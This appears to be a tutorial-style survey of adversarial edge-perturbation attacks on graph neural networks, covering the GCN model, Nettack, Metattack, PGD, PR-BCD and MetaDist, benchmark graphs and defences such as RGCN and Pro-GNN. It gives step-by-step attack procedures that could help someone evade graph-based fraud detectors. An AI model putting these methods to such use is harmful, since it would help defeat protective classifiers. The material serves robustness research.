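# Structural attacks on graph neural networks: simple edits, optimised attacks and the robust models RGCN and Pro-GNN

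## How can changing a few edges mislead a graph neural network?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as people and their friendships, bank accounts and the payments between them, or scientific papers and their citations. It is most often used to sort the members of the network into classes. It classifies each member using data about that member and the members linked to it, which usually makes it more accurate than a model that looks at each member alone. Because the prediction depends partly on these links, someone who cannot alter a member's own data may still change its predicted class by changing its links. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fraudsters who fake connections to customers with good credit to evade a fraud detector.

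A structural perturbation adds or removes edges in a graph and changes nothing else. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of adversarial attacks on graph neural networks. An optimised attack uses a model's gradients, or a search over its errors, to find the most damaging edges to change. A simple attack picks edges at random or by a fixed rule and needs no model. Well-known defences include Robust GCN (RGCN, 2019), which represents each node as a probability distribution instead of a point, and Pro-GNN (2020), which is designed to clean the graph while training the classifier.

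*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) compared seven attacks in a very large set of experiments. Surprisingly, a rule that uses no model beat all the optimised attacks in some settings. Both kinds of attack exploit the way a graph neural network uses links to make a prediction.

### Graphs and node classification

A graph consists of nodes and edges, which join pairs of nodes. In a citation network, each node is a paper, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. The adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges of a graph with $N$ nodes as an $N \times N$ table, where $A_{ij} = 1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 if not. Most of this research ignores which of the two papers cites the other, so the matrix is symmetric.

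Each node also has features. For a paper, these are typically a row of zeros and ones that records which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in it. The rows form the feature matrix $X$. Each paper belongs to one class, its topic.

Labelling papers by hand is slow, so the usual task is semi-supervised node classification, in which the model learns from a few labelled nodes and predicts the classes of the rest. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled papers per class. In Cora, a citation network with seven classes, that is 140 of 2,708 papers. The model trains on the words and citations of all the papers, including the unlabelled ones, so anyone who edits the graph before training also edits the training data.

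### The graph convolutional network

Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is the standard undefended model in this field, and most attacks and defences build on it. It works in layers. Each layer computes a new representation of every node from the previous one:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(S\, H^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\big), \qquad S_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{A}_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_i\, d_j}}$$

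The symbols mean the following.

- $H^{(l)}$ holds the representations at layer $l$, one row per node. At the start, $H^{(0)} = X$, the raw features.
- $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with the identity matrix added. This gives every node an edge to itself, so that its own features count along with those of its neighbours.
- $d_i$ is the number of edges of node $i$, including the one to itself.
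- $S$ is the normalised adjacency matrix. Dividing each entry of $\tilde{A}$ by $\sqrt{d_i\, d_j}$ keeps nodes with many edges from swamping the others.
- $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that the model learns in training.
- $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

For a single node $v$, the part of the formula that concerns an attacker comes down to a weighted sum over the set $\mathcal{N}_v$ of the node and its neighbours:

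$$a_v = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}_v} \frac{1}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_u||\mathcal{N}_v|}}\, h_u$$

Here $h_u$ is the current representation of node $u$, and $|\mathcal{N}_u|$ is the number of nodes in its own set. The weight depends only on how many edges the two nodes have, not on whether they resemble each other, so a GCN gives a planted neighbour the same weight as a genuine one with the same number of edges.

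The usual GCN has two layers, so a node's prediction draws on its neighbours and their neighbours. An attacker can therefore try to mislead the model about a target node in two ways. A direct attack changes the target's own edges, while an influencer attack changes only edges elsewhere in the graph, such as those between a neighbour and other nodes.

### Why one edge can be enough

Adding a single edge can change a node's predicted class, as a simple averaging model shows. The model assigns a node to class A if the average value of the node and its neighbours is above zero, and to class B if it is below. If a target node with value 0.2 has one neighbour with value 1, the average is (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6, so the model predicts class A. If an attacker then connects the target to a node with value −2, the average becomes (0.2 + 1 − 2)/3, or about −0.27, and the prediction changes to class B.

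If the same target has nine neighbours of value 1, the average starts at 0.92. Adding the same edge lowers it only to about 0.65, so the prediction doesn't change. The attacker would need to add five such edges to push the average below zero.

A GCN gives a new neighbour less weight the more edges that neighbour has, so an attacker does better to attach a node with few edges. The attacker can find such a node by counting edges, without any model. If the target's set has three members after the attack, a new neighbour whose set also has three members enters with weight 1/3, while a hub whose set has 48 members enters with weight 1/12.

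Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, explain this weakness using the breakdown point, a concept from robust statistics. It is the smallest share of planted values that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. If a node aggregates $n$ genuine values, the breakdown point of the weighted mean is $1/(n+1)$, because one sufficiently extreme planted value is enough. For the median it is 1/2, because the attacker must plant as many values as there are genuine ones. Real features are bounded (in a bag of words they are zeros and ones), so the breakdown point shows where the weakness is but doesn't measure how often an attack will succeed.

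Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN and then tried every possible change to a single edge at each node. Adding one edge could change the predicted class of 79.57% of nodes on Cora and 84.66% on Citeseer, another citation network. Deleting one edge worked for only about 14% of nodes on either graph. Allowing both kinds of change gave the same totals as additions alone, so any node whose class could be changed by a deletion could also be changed by an addition. This fits the averaging example, since a deletion can only remove a neighbour the node already has, while an addition lets the attacker choose from the whole graph.

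The most useful neighbour to plant is usually one from another class, because linked nodes tend to share a class, a property known as homophily. In a citation network, papers mostly cite papers in their own field, so the neighbours' features are good evidence about a node, and a neighbour from another field is misleading. Graphs in which this tendency is weak are called heterophilous. *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (Platonov, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2023) mentions dating networks, where most links join people of opposite genders.

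There are several ways to measure homophily. Edge homophily is the fraction of edges that join nodes of the same class. Node homophily is the fraction of a node's neighbours that share its class, averaged over all nodes. Both depend on the number of classes. With two classes of equal size, edges drawn at random give an edge homophily of about 0.5, and with ten, about 0.1. Platonov and colleagues therefore prefer adjusted homophily, which corrects for the number of same-class edges expected by chance.

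### What the attacker wants and how much they may change

A targeted attack aims to change the model's prediction for one chosen node, while a global attack aims to lower accuracy over the whole test set. For targeted attacks, researchers usually report the misclassification rate, which is the share of target nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack but gets wrong afterwards, out of all those it originally classified correctly. For global attacks, they report test accuracy after the attack.

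How close a node is to being misclassified depends on its classification margin. If $g(v)_c$ is the model's score for class $c$ at node $v$, and $y$ is the true class, the margin is

$$M_v = g(v)_y - \max_{c \neq y} g(v)_c$$

If a model gives a node's true class a probability of 0.5 and the runner-up 0.4, its margin at that node is 0.1. A negative margin means the prediction is wrong. The attack by Zügner and colleagues in effect tries to minimise this margin, measured in log-probabilities.

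With unlimited changes the task would be trivial, so every study sets a budget $\Delta$, the largest number of edges the attacker may add or remove:

$$\sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

where $A'$ is the adjacency matrix after the attack. The budget stands in for the requirement that nobody should notice. It is a rough stand-in, and Zügner and colleagues added a second condition, that the overall distribution of node degrees (a node's degree is its number of neighbours) stay almost unchanged. Many later studies use the budget alone.

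Budgets are not comparable from paper to paper. Ngo and colleagues allow between one and five edges per target, whatever its degree. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, set the budget as a percentage of the target's degree, up to 200%. At a budget of 70%, an attacker may change seven edges of a node that has ten. Both approaches are valid, but a fixed budget makes well-connected nodes look safe, an advantage that a proportional budget largely removes.

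### Before training or after it

An evasion attack changes the graph after training, so the model's parameters stay the same. A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, and the model learns from the altered version. Poisoning is arguably the more realistic case when the model trains on the same graph it will later make predictions on, as in the citation example.

It is also the harder one to solve, because the attacker has to predict how the model will turn out. Formally it is an optimisation on two levels:

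$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A', X),\, y\big)$$

At the outer level, the attacker searches the set $\Phi(A)$ of graphs that the budget permits for the graph $A'$ that maximises the attack loss $\ell_{\text{attack}}$. This loss measures how badly the model $f$ does on the nodes under attack, whose true classes are $y$. At the inner level, training picks the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the ordinary training loss $\ell_{\text{train}}$ on the same altered graph. Each $A'$ has its own $\theta^*$, so in principle the attacker must train a new model for each candidate graph. In an evasion attack, the clean graph $A$ replaces $A'$ in the inner problem, so $\theta^*$ is the same for every candidate and one training run is enough.

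Even then, the search grows quickly with the number of edges changed. An attacker can check each of the 2,707 possible edges of a node in Cora, but there are about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ ways to choose five of them. Exhaustive tests like that of Chen and colleagues are therefore feasible only for very few changes, and optimised attacks rely on approximations.

A common shortcut for poisoning is to solve the evasion problem and then train the model on the resulting graph. The attack can become more effective after retraining. Ngo and colleagues tested each altered graph on the trained model and again after retraining. On Citeseer, with a single edge changed, Zügner and colleagues' attack misled a GCN on 28% of targets before retraining and 36% after.

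### What the attacker knows

Studies also differ in how much they let the attacker see.

- In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything: the parameters, the graph, the features and the labels.
- In a gray-box attack, they have the training data and labels but not the parameters. They can train a model of their own, the surrogate, and attack that in place of the victim, the model they actually want to mislead.
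- In a black-box attack, they have neither parameters nor labels. In the definition of Jin and colleagues they still see the graph and the features, and may query the model for its outputs.

A transfer attack computes a perturbation on one model and applies it to another, so every attack through a surrogate is a transfer attack. An adaptive attack runs against the defended model itself and takes its defence into account. If a defence deletes edges between dissimilar papers, for instance, an adaptive attacker considers only edges that the defence will keep, while a transfer attack may use its whole budget on edges that the defence will delete.

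A successful attack shows that a model is weak, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is robust, because a better attack might succeed. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore argue that only adaptive attacks give a trustworthy estimate of robustness, though they grant that transfer attacks matter for security, since a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model. Ngo and colleagues take this more practical view. They run one gradient attack directly on defended models and call it adaptive, but they exclude attacks designed to get round a particular defence.

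Attackers' knowledge of the victim model may partly explain why published success rates differ so much. With one edge, Chen and colleagues could change the prediction for about 80% of nodes on Cora. The best attack in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, also limited to one edge, misled a GCN on about a third of its Cora targets. Chen and colleagues tried every edge on the victim itself. The benchmark's attackers had to use a surrogate, and their targets deliberately included well-connected nodes and nodes with a large margin, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

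### The graphs used in the tests

Most of the evidence comes from six graphs. Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are strongly homophilous citation networks. Chameleon and Squirrel are heterophilous networks of Wikipedia articles, in which edges represent mutual links and an article's class is one of five bands of monthly traffic. The sixth, ogbn-arxiv, is a citation network of computer science papers from *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), a collection of larger datasets. Cora ML is closely related to Cora but needs its own row.

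| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 |
| Cora ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 2,879 | 7 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 36,101 | 3,132 | 5 |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 217,073 | 3,148 | 5 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 |

The figures for Cora, Citeseer and PubMed come from Kipf and Welling, those for Cora ML from Chen and colleagues, and the rest from Ngo and colleagues. Cora has two edges per node and Squirrel has about 42, so one added edge is a much larger share of a typical neighbourhood in Cora than in Squirrel.

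Papers use the name "Cora" for different graphs. Kipf and Welling and Ngo and colleagues use Cora. Zügner and colleagues and Mujkanovic and colleagues use Cora ML, which has about 50% more edges and twice as many features, though Zügner and colleagues label one of their plots "Cora". Many papers also keep only the largest connected component, the biggest group of nodes that can all reach one another along edges. For Cora, that leaves 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges. Ngo and colleagues list 2,708 nodes and 5,069 edges, which combines the full graph's node count with the component's edge count. Citeseer has the same problem. A gap of a few percentage points between two papers' results may therefore come from the data rather than the attack.

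Chameleon and Squirrel have a more serious flaw. Platonov and colleagues found that 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277 nodes and 2,978 of Squirrel's 5,201 are duplicates, meaning they have exactly the same traffic figure and neighbours as another node. Since copies of one article appear in both the training and the test set, a model can recover a label by matching neighbourhoods. GraphSAGE, another standard graph neural network, classified 75% of the duplicates in Chameleon correctly but only 46% of the other nodes. Platonov and colleagues released filtered versions, but the originals are still widely used. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) uses them for its main results and puts the filtered graphs in an appendix, and the node counts in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark match the originals. A model that identifies a node by its exact list of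 neighbours may fail when an attack changes that list, so a high misclassification rate on these graphs may partly reflect that shortcut.

### Two meanings of "non-optimised"

"Optimised" can mean two things here. It describes attacks, but papers also discuss models and defences that nobody has optimised.

The first concerns tuning. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate. Model selection means trying many combinations and keeping the one with the best accuracy on a validation set, a group of labelled nodes held back for this purpose. A model that has not been through this process is untuned. Ngo and colleagues criticise earlier studies for attacking such models, which they call "fixed, non-optimized model configurations". The practice dates back to the original GCN, which Kipf and Welling tuned on Cora and then used with the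 same settings on Citeseer and PubMed.

In the second sense, a defence is non-optimised if its designers never tested it against an adaptive attack, meaning one built to defeat that defence. They therefore never had to fix the weaknesses such an attack would expose. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences and found that almost none had been tested this way.

Ngo and colleagues tuned RGCN by trying 324 configurations on each split of the data, but they did not design an attack around its use of distributions. Mujkanovic and colleagues did attack RGCN and Pro-GNN adaptively. They also tuned both models, though for a different goal, which was to improve robustness against their own attacks while keeping accuracy on the clean graph constant. They did this because many defences had done poorly with the settings that their designers recommended. They tuned the undefended GCN in the same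 way, so that a defence could not look good merely because its rival was untuned.

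## How do optimised attacks choose which edges to change?

An optimised attack searches for the edge changes that most increase an attack loss, a number that measures how badly a model performs. There are too many possible sets of changes to try them all, so the attacker estimates how much each change would raise the loss. The main attacks differ in how they make this estimate, whether they account for retraining, and whether they choose edges one by one or all together.

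### FGA: following the gradient

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, proposed the simplest of these attacks, the fast gradient attack (FGA). It is a targeted attack that reuses the calculus of training. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights to lower it. FGA keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss at the target node $t$ changes with each entry of the adjacency matrix:

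$$g_{ij} = \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial A_{ij}}, \qquad L_t = -\ln p_t(y_t)$$

Here $p_t(y_t)$ is the probability the model gives to the target's true class, and $L_t$ is the cross-entropy loss. If $g_{ij}$ is positive, adding an edge between $i$ and $j$ should raise the loss, and if it is negative, deleting the edge should raise the loss. The attack has five steps.

1. Train a GCN on the clean graph.
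2. Compute the gradient for every pair of nodes, averaging $g_{ij}$ and $g_{ji}$ because edges have no direction.
3. Discard impossible changes, such as adding an edge that already exists.
4. Make the change with the largest absolute gradient.
5. Recompute the gradients on the altered graph and repeat until the budget runs out.

The attacker therefore needs the parameters of a trained GCN, either the victim's or those of a surrogate.

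In their main test, Chen, Wu and colleagues attacked 20 nodes per class and allowed up to 20 changes for each. When FGA could change only the target's own edges, it misled a GCN on every target in Cora and Citeseer. The average node in these graphs has only three or four neighbours, so 20 changes is a very generous limit. The number of changes FGA needed is more informative, averaging 3.2 in Cora and 3.9 in Citeseer. The 40 best-connected nodes in Cora were harder to attack, and FGA misled the model on 87% of them with an average of 6.6 changes.

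The method's weakness is that a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while an edge is either present or absent. In the earlier averaging model, suppose a target has an average of 0.6 over itself and one neighbour, and the attacker links it to a node of value −2. If the new edge has strength $a$, the average becomes $(1.2 - 2a)/(2 + a)$. The slope at $a = 0$ is −1.3, so the gradient predicts that a full edge ($a = 1$) will lower the average to −0.7, but the average falls only to −0.27.

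Such an error matters only if it changes the ranking of the edges, which can happen in a GCN. The weight of a new neighbour depends on how many edges it has, and the gradient does not account for the edge that the attacker adds. The neighbour's true weight is about 29% lower than the gradient implies if its only previous edge was the one to itself, but only about 1% lower if it already had 48 edges.

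Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, reduced the error by averaging the gradient at several points between "no edge" and "full edge". Of 100 random nodes tested per graph, the GCN still classified 4 correctly in Cora and 6 in Citeseer when the attack used plain gradients, compared with 0 and 1 when it used averaged gradients. Plain gradients were therefore already nearly as effective on these sparse graphs.

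### Nettack: scoring each edge exactly

Nettack, the 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues, avoids the gradient problem by computing what each change would really do, though only on a simplified model. Its surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the non-linear function between the layers. The two weight matrices then merge into one, $W$, and the class scores of all nodes are simply $S^2XW$, where $S$ is the normalised adjacency matrix. The attack loss for a target $v$ with class $y$ is

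$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \neq y}\,[S^2XW]_{vc} - [S^2XW]_{vy}$$

This is the classification margin with its sign reversed, so a positive value means that the surrogate gets the target wrong.

The attacker trains the surrogate once, on the clean graph. After that, $XW$ is constant, and an edge change affects the target only through one row of $S^2$. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of this row in constant time, which makes it practical to compute the exact loss after every allowed change. Nettack makes the change with the highest loss, updates the graph and repeats the process. It can also change node features, and it scores those changes in the same way.

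Before scoring an edge, Nettack checks that the change would not visibly alter the distribution of node degrees. It fits a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree $d$ falls as $d^{-\alpha}$, to the original graph, to the altered graph, and to both pooled together. It then computes

$$\Lambda = 2\,\big(\ell_{\text{original}} + \ell_{\text{altered}} - \ell_{\text{pooled}}\big)$$

where each $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the degrees under the fitted law. If two separate laws fit much better than one shared law, the degrees have changed noticeably. Nettack allows only changes that keep $\Lambda$ below about 0.004. This is very strict: two samples from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time. Even so, the attack still succeeded with the test in place.

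Nettack needs the graph, the features and the training labels, but nothing from the victim model. Its choice of changes is approximate because the surrogate is linear, unlike the victim, and the surrogate's weights stay fixed although the victim will retrain on the altered graph. The search is also greedy. It takes the best single change at each step and never goes back, so it can miss changes that work only together. For example, an edge between two distant nodes has no effect on the target until one of them becomes the target's neighbour, so the search assigns that edge no value before then.

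To test the attack, Zügner and colleagues chose 40 correctly classified targets on each of five data splits: the 10 with the largest margin, the 10 with the smallest and 20 at random. They set the budget to the target's degree plus two and retrained the victim model after the attack. The third graph in the table is PolBlogs, a dense network of US political blogs with two classes and no node features. The gradient baseline resembles FGA, and the random baseline links the target to random nodes of other classes.

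| Share of targets that a GCN classifies correctly | Cora ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random baseline | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Gradient baseline | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Nettack, changing only other nodes | 67% | 62% | 86% |
| Nettack, changing the target directly | 1% | 2% | 6% |

These results established that a GCN is easy to mislead, but they don't show how few edge changes it takes, because a budget of degree plus two is enough to delete all the target's genuine neighbours and add two false ones. On the citation graphs, Nettack could also change words, though Zügner and colleagues found that edge changes raised the surrogate's loss more than word changes did.

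It is less clear whether exact scores work better than gradients. In the table, exact scores beat gradients only slightly on the citation graphs but by a wide margin on PolBlogs. Chen, Wu and colleagues found instead that their gradient method, FGA, beat Nettack on all three networks, with 100% against 93% on Cora. Nettack's degree test, which rules out some edges that FGA may use, could account for part of the gap. Each team also ran the rival method itself.

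### Metattack: differentiating through training

FGA and Nettack attack one node at a time and treat the weights as fixed. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduces Metattack, which poisons the graph to lower accuracy over the whole test set. Metattack accounts for retraining by treating the graph as a hyperparameter and computing the gradient of the final loss through the entire training run.

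Suppose training takes $T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A)$$

Every step uses the graph $A$, so the final weights $\theta_T$ depend on it too. The full gradient of the attack loss, called the meta-gradient, therefore has two parts:

$$\frac{d\,\ell_{\text{attack}}}{dA} = \frac{\partial\,\ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial\,\ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial \theta_T}\cdot\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

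The first term is the effect of an edge on a model with fixed weights, and FGA uses only this term. The second is the effect of the edge on the weights, which Metattack computes by working back through the training steps from $\theta_T$ to $\theta_0$.

The attacker also needs labels to compute the loss, but doesn't know the test labels. Metattack's stronger variant first trains the surrogate on the clean graph and uses its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as pseudo-labels. It then repeats the following steps.

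1. Train the linear surrogate from scratch on the current graph, for 100 steps.
2. Compute the loss on the unlabelled nodes and its meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
3. Reverse the sign for existing edges, since the only possible change there is a deletion.
4. Make the highest-scoring change that passes Nettack's degree test.

Metattack takes about 400 rounds, each with its own training run, to change 5% of the edges in Cora ML. Like Nettack, it needs no access to the victim model. It accounts for retraining, but only of the surrogate. It still uses gradients to estimate the effect of adding or removing an edge, which is an all-or-nothing change. It also picks edges greedily and depends on pseudo-labels that may be wrong.

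Changing 5% of the edges reduced a retrained GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to 75.5% on Cora ML, from 71.5% to 65.4% on Citeseer and from 93.6% to 77.5% on PolBlogs. On Citeseer, the GCN was then less accurate than a simple classifier that ignores the edges. When Zügner and Günnemann dropped the second term of the gradient, accuracy on Cora ML fell only to 82.8%, so nearly all the damage there came from modelling the training run.

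Another of their experiments also shows that Metattack works mainly by making the model learn bad weights. They poisoned the Cora ML graph by changing 25% of its edges. With weights learned from the clean graph, the model was 85% accurate on the clean graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one. With weights learned from the poisoned graph, its accuracy on the clean graph was only 52%.

### PGD: optimising all the edges together

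A greedy attack cannot undo an early choice that turns out to be poor. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen et al., 2019) avoids this by applying projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method of constrained optimisation, to all possible edge changes at once. Each possible change has a variable $s_{ij}$, which is 1 if the attacker makes the change and 0 if not. The method relaxes the problem by allowing any value between 0 and 1, so that the attack can adjust every variable gradually.

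1. Take a gradient step that raises the attack loss, which alters all the variables together.
2. Project the result back to the budget $\Delta$. If the variables add up to more than $\Delta$, subtract the same amount from each and clip them to between 0 and 1, choosing the amount so that the total is exactly $\Delta$.
3. Repeat these two steps, 200 times in the original experiments.
4. Treat each final value as a probability and draw 20 random sets of changes. Keep the most damaging one that respects the budget.

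An edge that looked useful early on can lose its weight to a better one later. However, the relaxed problem differs from the real one because it allows fractional changes. Suppose the budget is two edges and the optimisation ends with four changes at 0.5 each. The resulting graph is damaging, but a real attack can only make whole changes. Sampling gives 16 equally likely sets of whole changes. Of these, 11 stay within the budget, and none produces the graph that the optimisation evaluated.

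PGD also needs gradients from a model with known weights, which in the original tests was the victim itself. With 5% of edges changed and no retraining, PGD lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.8% to 72.0%, while a greedy gradient attack lowered it to 74.8% and Metattack to 77.3%. On Citeseer, the best PGD variant lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 62.9%.

The advantage does not carry over to poisoning. Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, trained GCNs from scratch on graphs altered by several attacks, again with 5% of edges changed. On Cora, PGD with a cross-entropy loss did not lower accuracy, which was 83.7% compared with 82.8% on the clean graph. PGD with a different loss lowered it to 80.5%, and Metattack lowered it to 75.2%. Edge changes that mislead a model with fixed weights may have little effect once the model can learn new weights. Xu and colleagues had anticipated this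 with a second version of their attack, which alternates between updating the weights and updating the edges. Meta-PGD, which Mujkanovic and colleagues later used against defended models, combines PGD with gradients computed through the training process.

### Larger graphs: PR-BCD, SGA and GOttack

PGD keeps a variable for every pair of nodes. This is manageable for Cora, which has about 3.7 million pairs, but ogbn-arxiv has 14 billion. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) estimate that ogbn-arxiv's full adjacency matrix alone would take about 115 GB of memory. Their attack, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), runs PGD on a small random block of pairs and keeps changing which pairs are in the block.

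Each variable in the block starts at zero. After a gradient step and a projection to the budget, many are zero again, which means those changes did not look useful. PR-BCD replaces these pairs with new random ones and keeps the rest. If fewer than half are zero, it also drops the lowest values, so at least half of the block is always new. After a set number of rounds, it stops replacing pairs, fine-tunes the remaining values and samples a final set of changes as PGD does. Memory use depends on the size of the block rather than the total number of pairs.

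PR-BCD has the same relaxation gap as PGD, and it can also miss a harmful edge because it never samples it. This seems to matter little on small graphs. With a budget of 10% of the edges in Cora ML, PGD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 66.2%, and PR-BCD lowered it to 64.5%. The same altered graphs lowered RGCN's accuracy from 81.9% to 67.1% and 66.4% respectively, so RGCN did only slightly better than the GCN even though neither attack targeted it. Large graphs are also vulnerable. On a network of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the edges lowered accuracy below 60%, roughly that of a model that ignores the edges.

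SGA, from *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020), saves memory by using a linear surrogate like Nettack's and computing gradients only in a small subgraph around the target, to which it adds some promising nodes from elsewhere. Geisler and colleagues compared it with a targeted version of PR-BCD that attacks the victim directly. On ogbn-arxiv, with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree and no retraining, PR-BCD misled a GCN on 92% of targets and SGA on 58%. On Cora ML the two were almost equal, at 38% and 36%.

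GOttack (Alom, Ngo, Kantarcioglu and Akcora, 2025) uses graph orbits to choose edges. Orbits are the distinct positions a node can hold in a small subgraph, such as the middle or the end of a three-node chain. Alom and Ngo are also the first two authors listed on Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, which tests GOttack alongside FGA and Nettack.

### Why cross-entropy is a poor loss for global attacks

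The choice of attack loss can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Cross-entropy is the natural loss for an attacker to raise, because most models train on it. It works well enough for a targeted attack, which has only one node to mislead. It suits a global attack less well, because the attacker has to divide one budget among thousands of nodes and aims to turn as many correct predictions as possible into wrong ones. Pushing an already misclassified node further in the same direction raises the cross-entropy a great deal but does nothing for that aim.

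For example, suppose a model with two classes gives the true class a probability of 0.05 at one node, 0.55 at a second and 0.95 at a third. The model already misclassifies the first node, so the best one to attack is the second, which it barely gets right. The table shows how strongly each loss directs an attack towards each node, measured as the total size of the loss's gradient with respect to the node's class scores.

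| Attack loss | Already wrong (0.05) | Barely right (0.55) | Clearly right (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Carlini–Wagner margin | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Tanh margin | 0.02 | 1.92 | 0.02 |
| Negative probability | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy gives the most weight to nodes that the model already misclassifies. When Geisler and colleagues let such an attack change 1% of the edges in PubMed, a large part of that budget went to nodes that were misclassified from the start. On large graphs, they often saw the loss rise while accuracy stayed the same.

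The other losses in the table avoid this in different ways. The Carlini–Wagner margin, borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, is the gap between the score of the true class and that of its closest rival. It ignores nodes once they are wrong, but it pulls equally on all the others, so an attacker may spend the budget on confident nodes without changing a single prediction. Geisler and colleagues proposed two replacements. Masked cross-entropy is ordinary cross-entropy computed only over nodes that the model still gets right. The tanh margin is

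$$\ell = \tanh\Big(\max_{c \neq y} z_c - z_y\Big)$$

where $z_c$ is the model's raw score for class $c$. The function is steep near zero, where a prediction is about to change, and flat far from it in both directions.

Masked cross-entropy suits greedy attacks. On PubMed, a greedy gradient attack lowered a GCN's accuracy twice as much with masked cross-entropy as with ordinary cross-entropy. It hardly helped PGD, because a node drops out of the loss as soon as it is misclassified and no longer contributes to the gradient. The projection step then shrinks the edge changes that affected the node, and it is classified correctly again. The tanh margin prevents this because a node still contributes to the gradient for a while after its prediction has changed, so Geisler and colleagues used it for PGD and PR-BCD.

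The last row is the loss used by GraD, a 2023 version of Metattack. This loss replaces the logarithm of the true class's probability with the probability itself. In Peng and Xu's tests on Cora, Metattack lowered a retrained GCN's accuracy to 75.2%, and GraD lowered it to 69.5%.

### MetaDist: a recent global attack

Peng and Xu's own attack, MetaDist, also builds on Metattack. The first of its three changes is to keep the whole probability distribution over classes for each unlabelled node, whereas Metattack assigns the node a single pseudo-label even when the surrogate gives several classes nearly equal probability. A "teacher" model, first trained on the clean graph, supplies a distribution $P$ for each node, and a "student" model trained on the altered graph supplies a distribution $Q$. The attack looks for edge changes that increase the difference between $P$ and $Q$.

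The second change is the loss that measures this distance, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one node it is

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The gradient of Peng and Xu's loss is small when the student confidently agrees or confidently disagrees with the teacher, so it is largest for undecided nodes. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives the ordinary divergence, which has the same fault as cross-entropy. Peng and Xu also report that their loss has gradients more than ten times larger than GraD's. Size alone cannot explain an advantage, because multiplying every gradient by ten leaves the ranking of the edges unchanged, so the shape of the loss must matter too.

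Finally, MetaDist updates the teacher by one small step per round, using the student's latest training gradient. A teacher trained only on the clean graph becomes a poor guide as the changes accumulate, but one fully retrained on the altered graph would be identical to the student.

Peng and Xu computed all the attacks on an ordinary GCN surrogate, changed 5% of the edges and then trained each victim model from scratch ten times. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

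| Graph | Victim | Clean | Metattack | GraD | MetaDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 82.8 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 67.2 |
| Cora | RGCN | 83.6 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 71.8 |
| Cora | Pro-GNN | 85.0 | 81.9 | 79.9 | 78.7 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 95.2 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 68.1 |
| PolBlogs | RGCN | 95.4 | 78.0 | 74.7 | 68.4 |
| PolBlogs | Pro-GNN | 95.6 | 94.3 | 92.2 | 85.6 |

On PolBlogs, RGCN was no more robust than the GCN. Pro-GNN held up much better, but how robust it looked depended on the attack. Metattack lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point and MetaDist by ten. These are all transfer attacks, and an attack designed around Pro-GNN's defence could do more damage.

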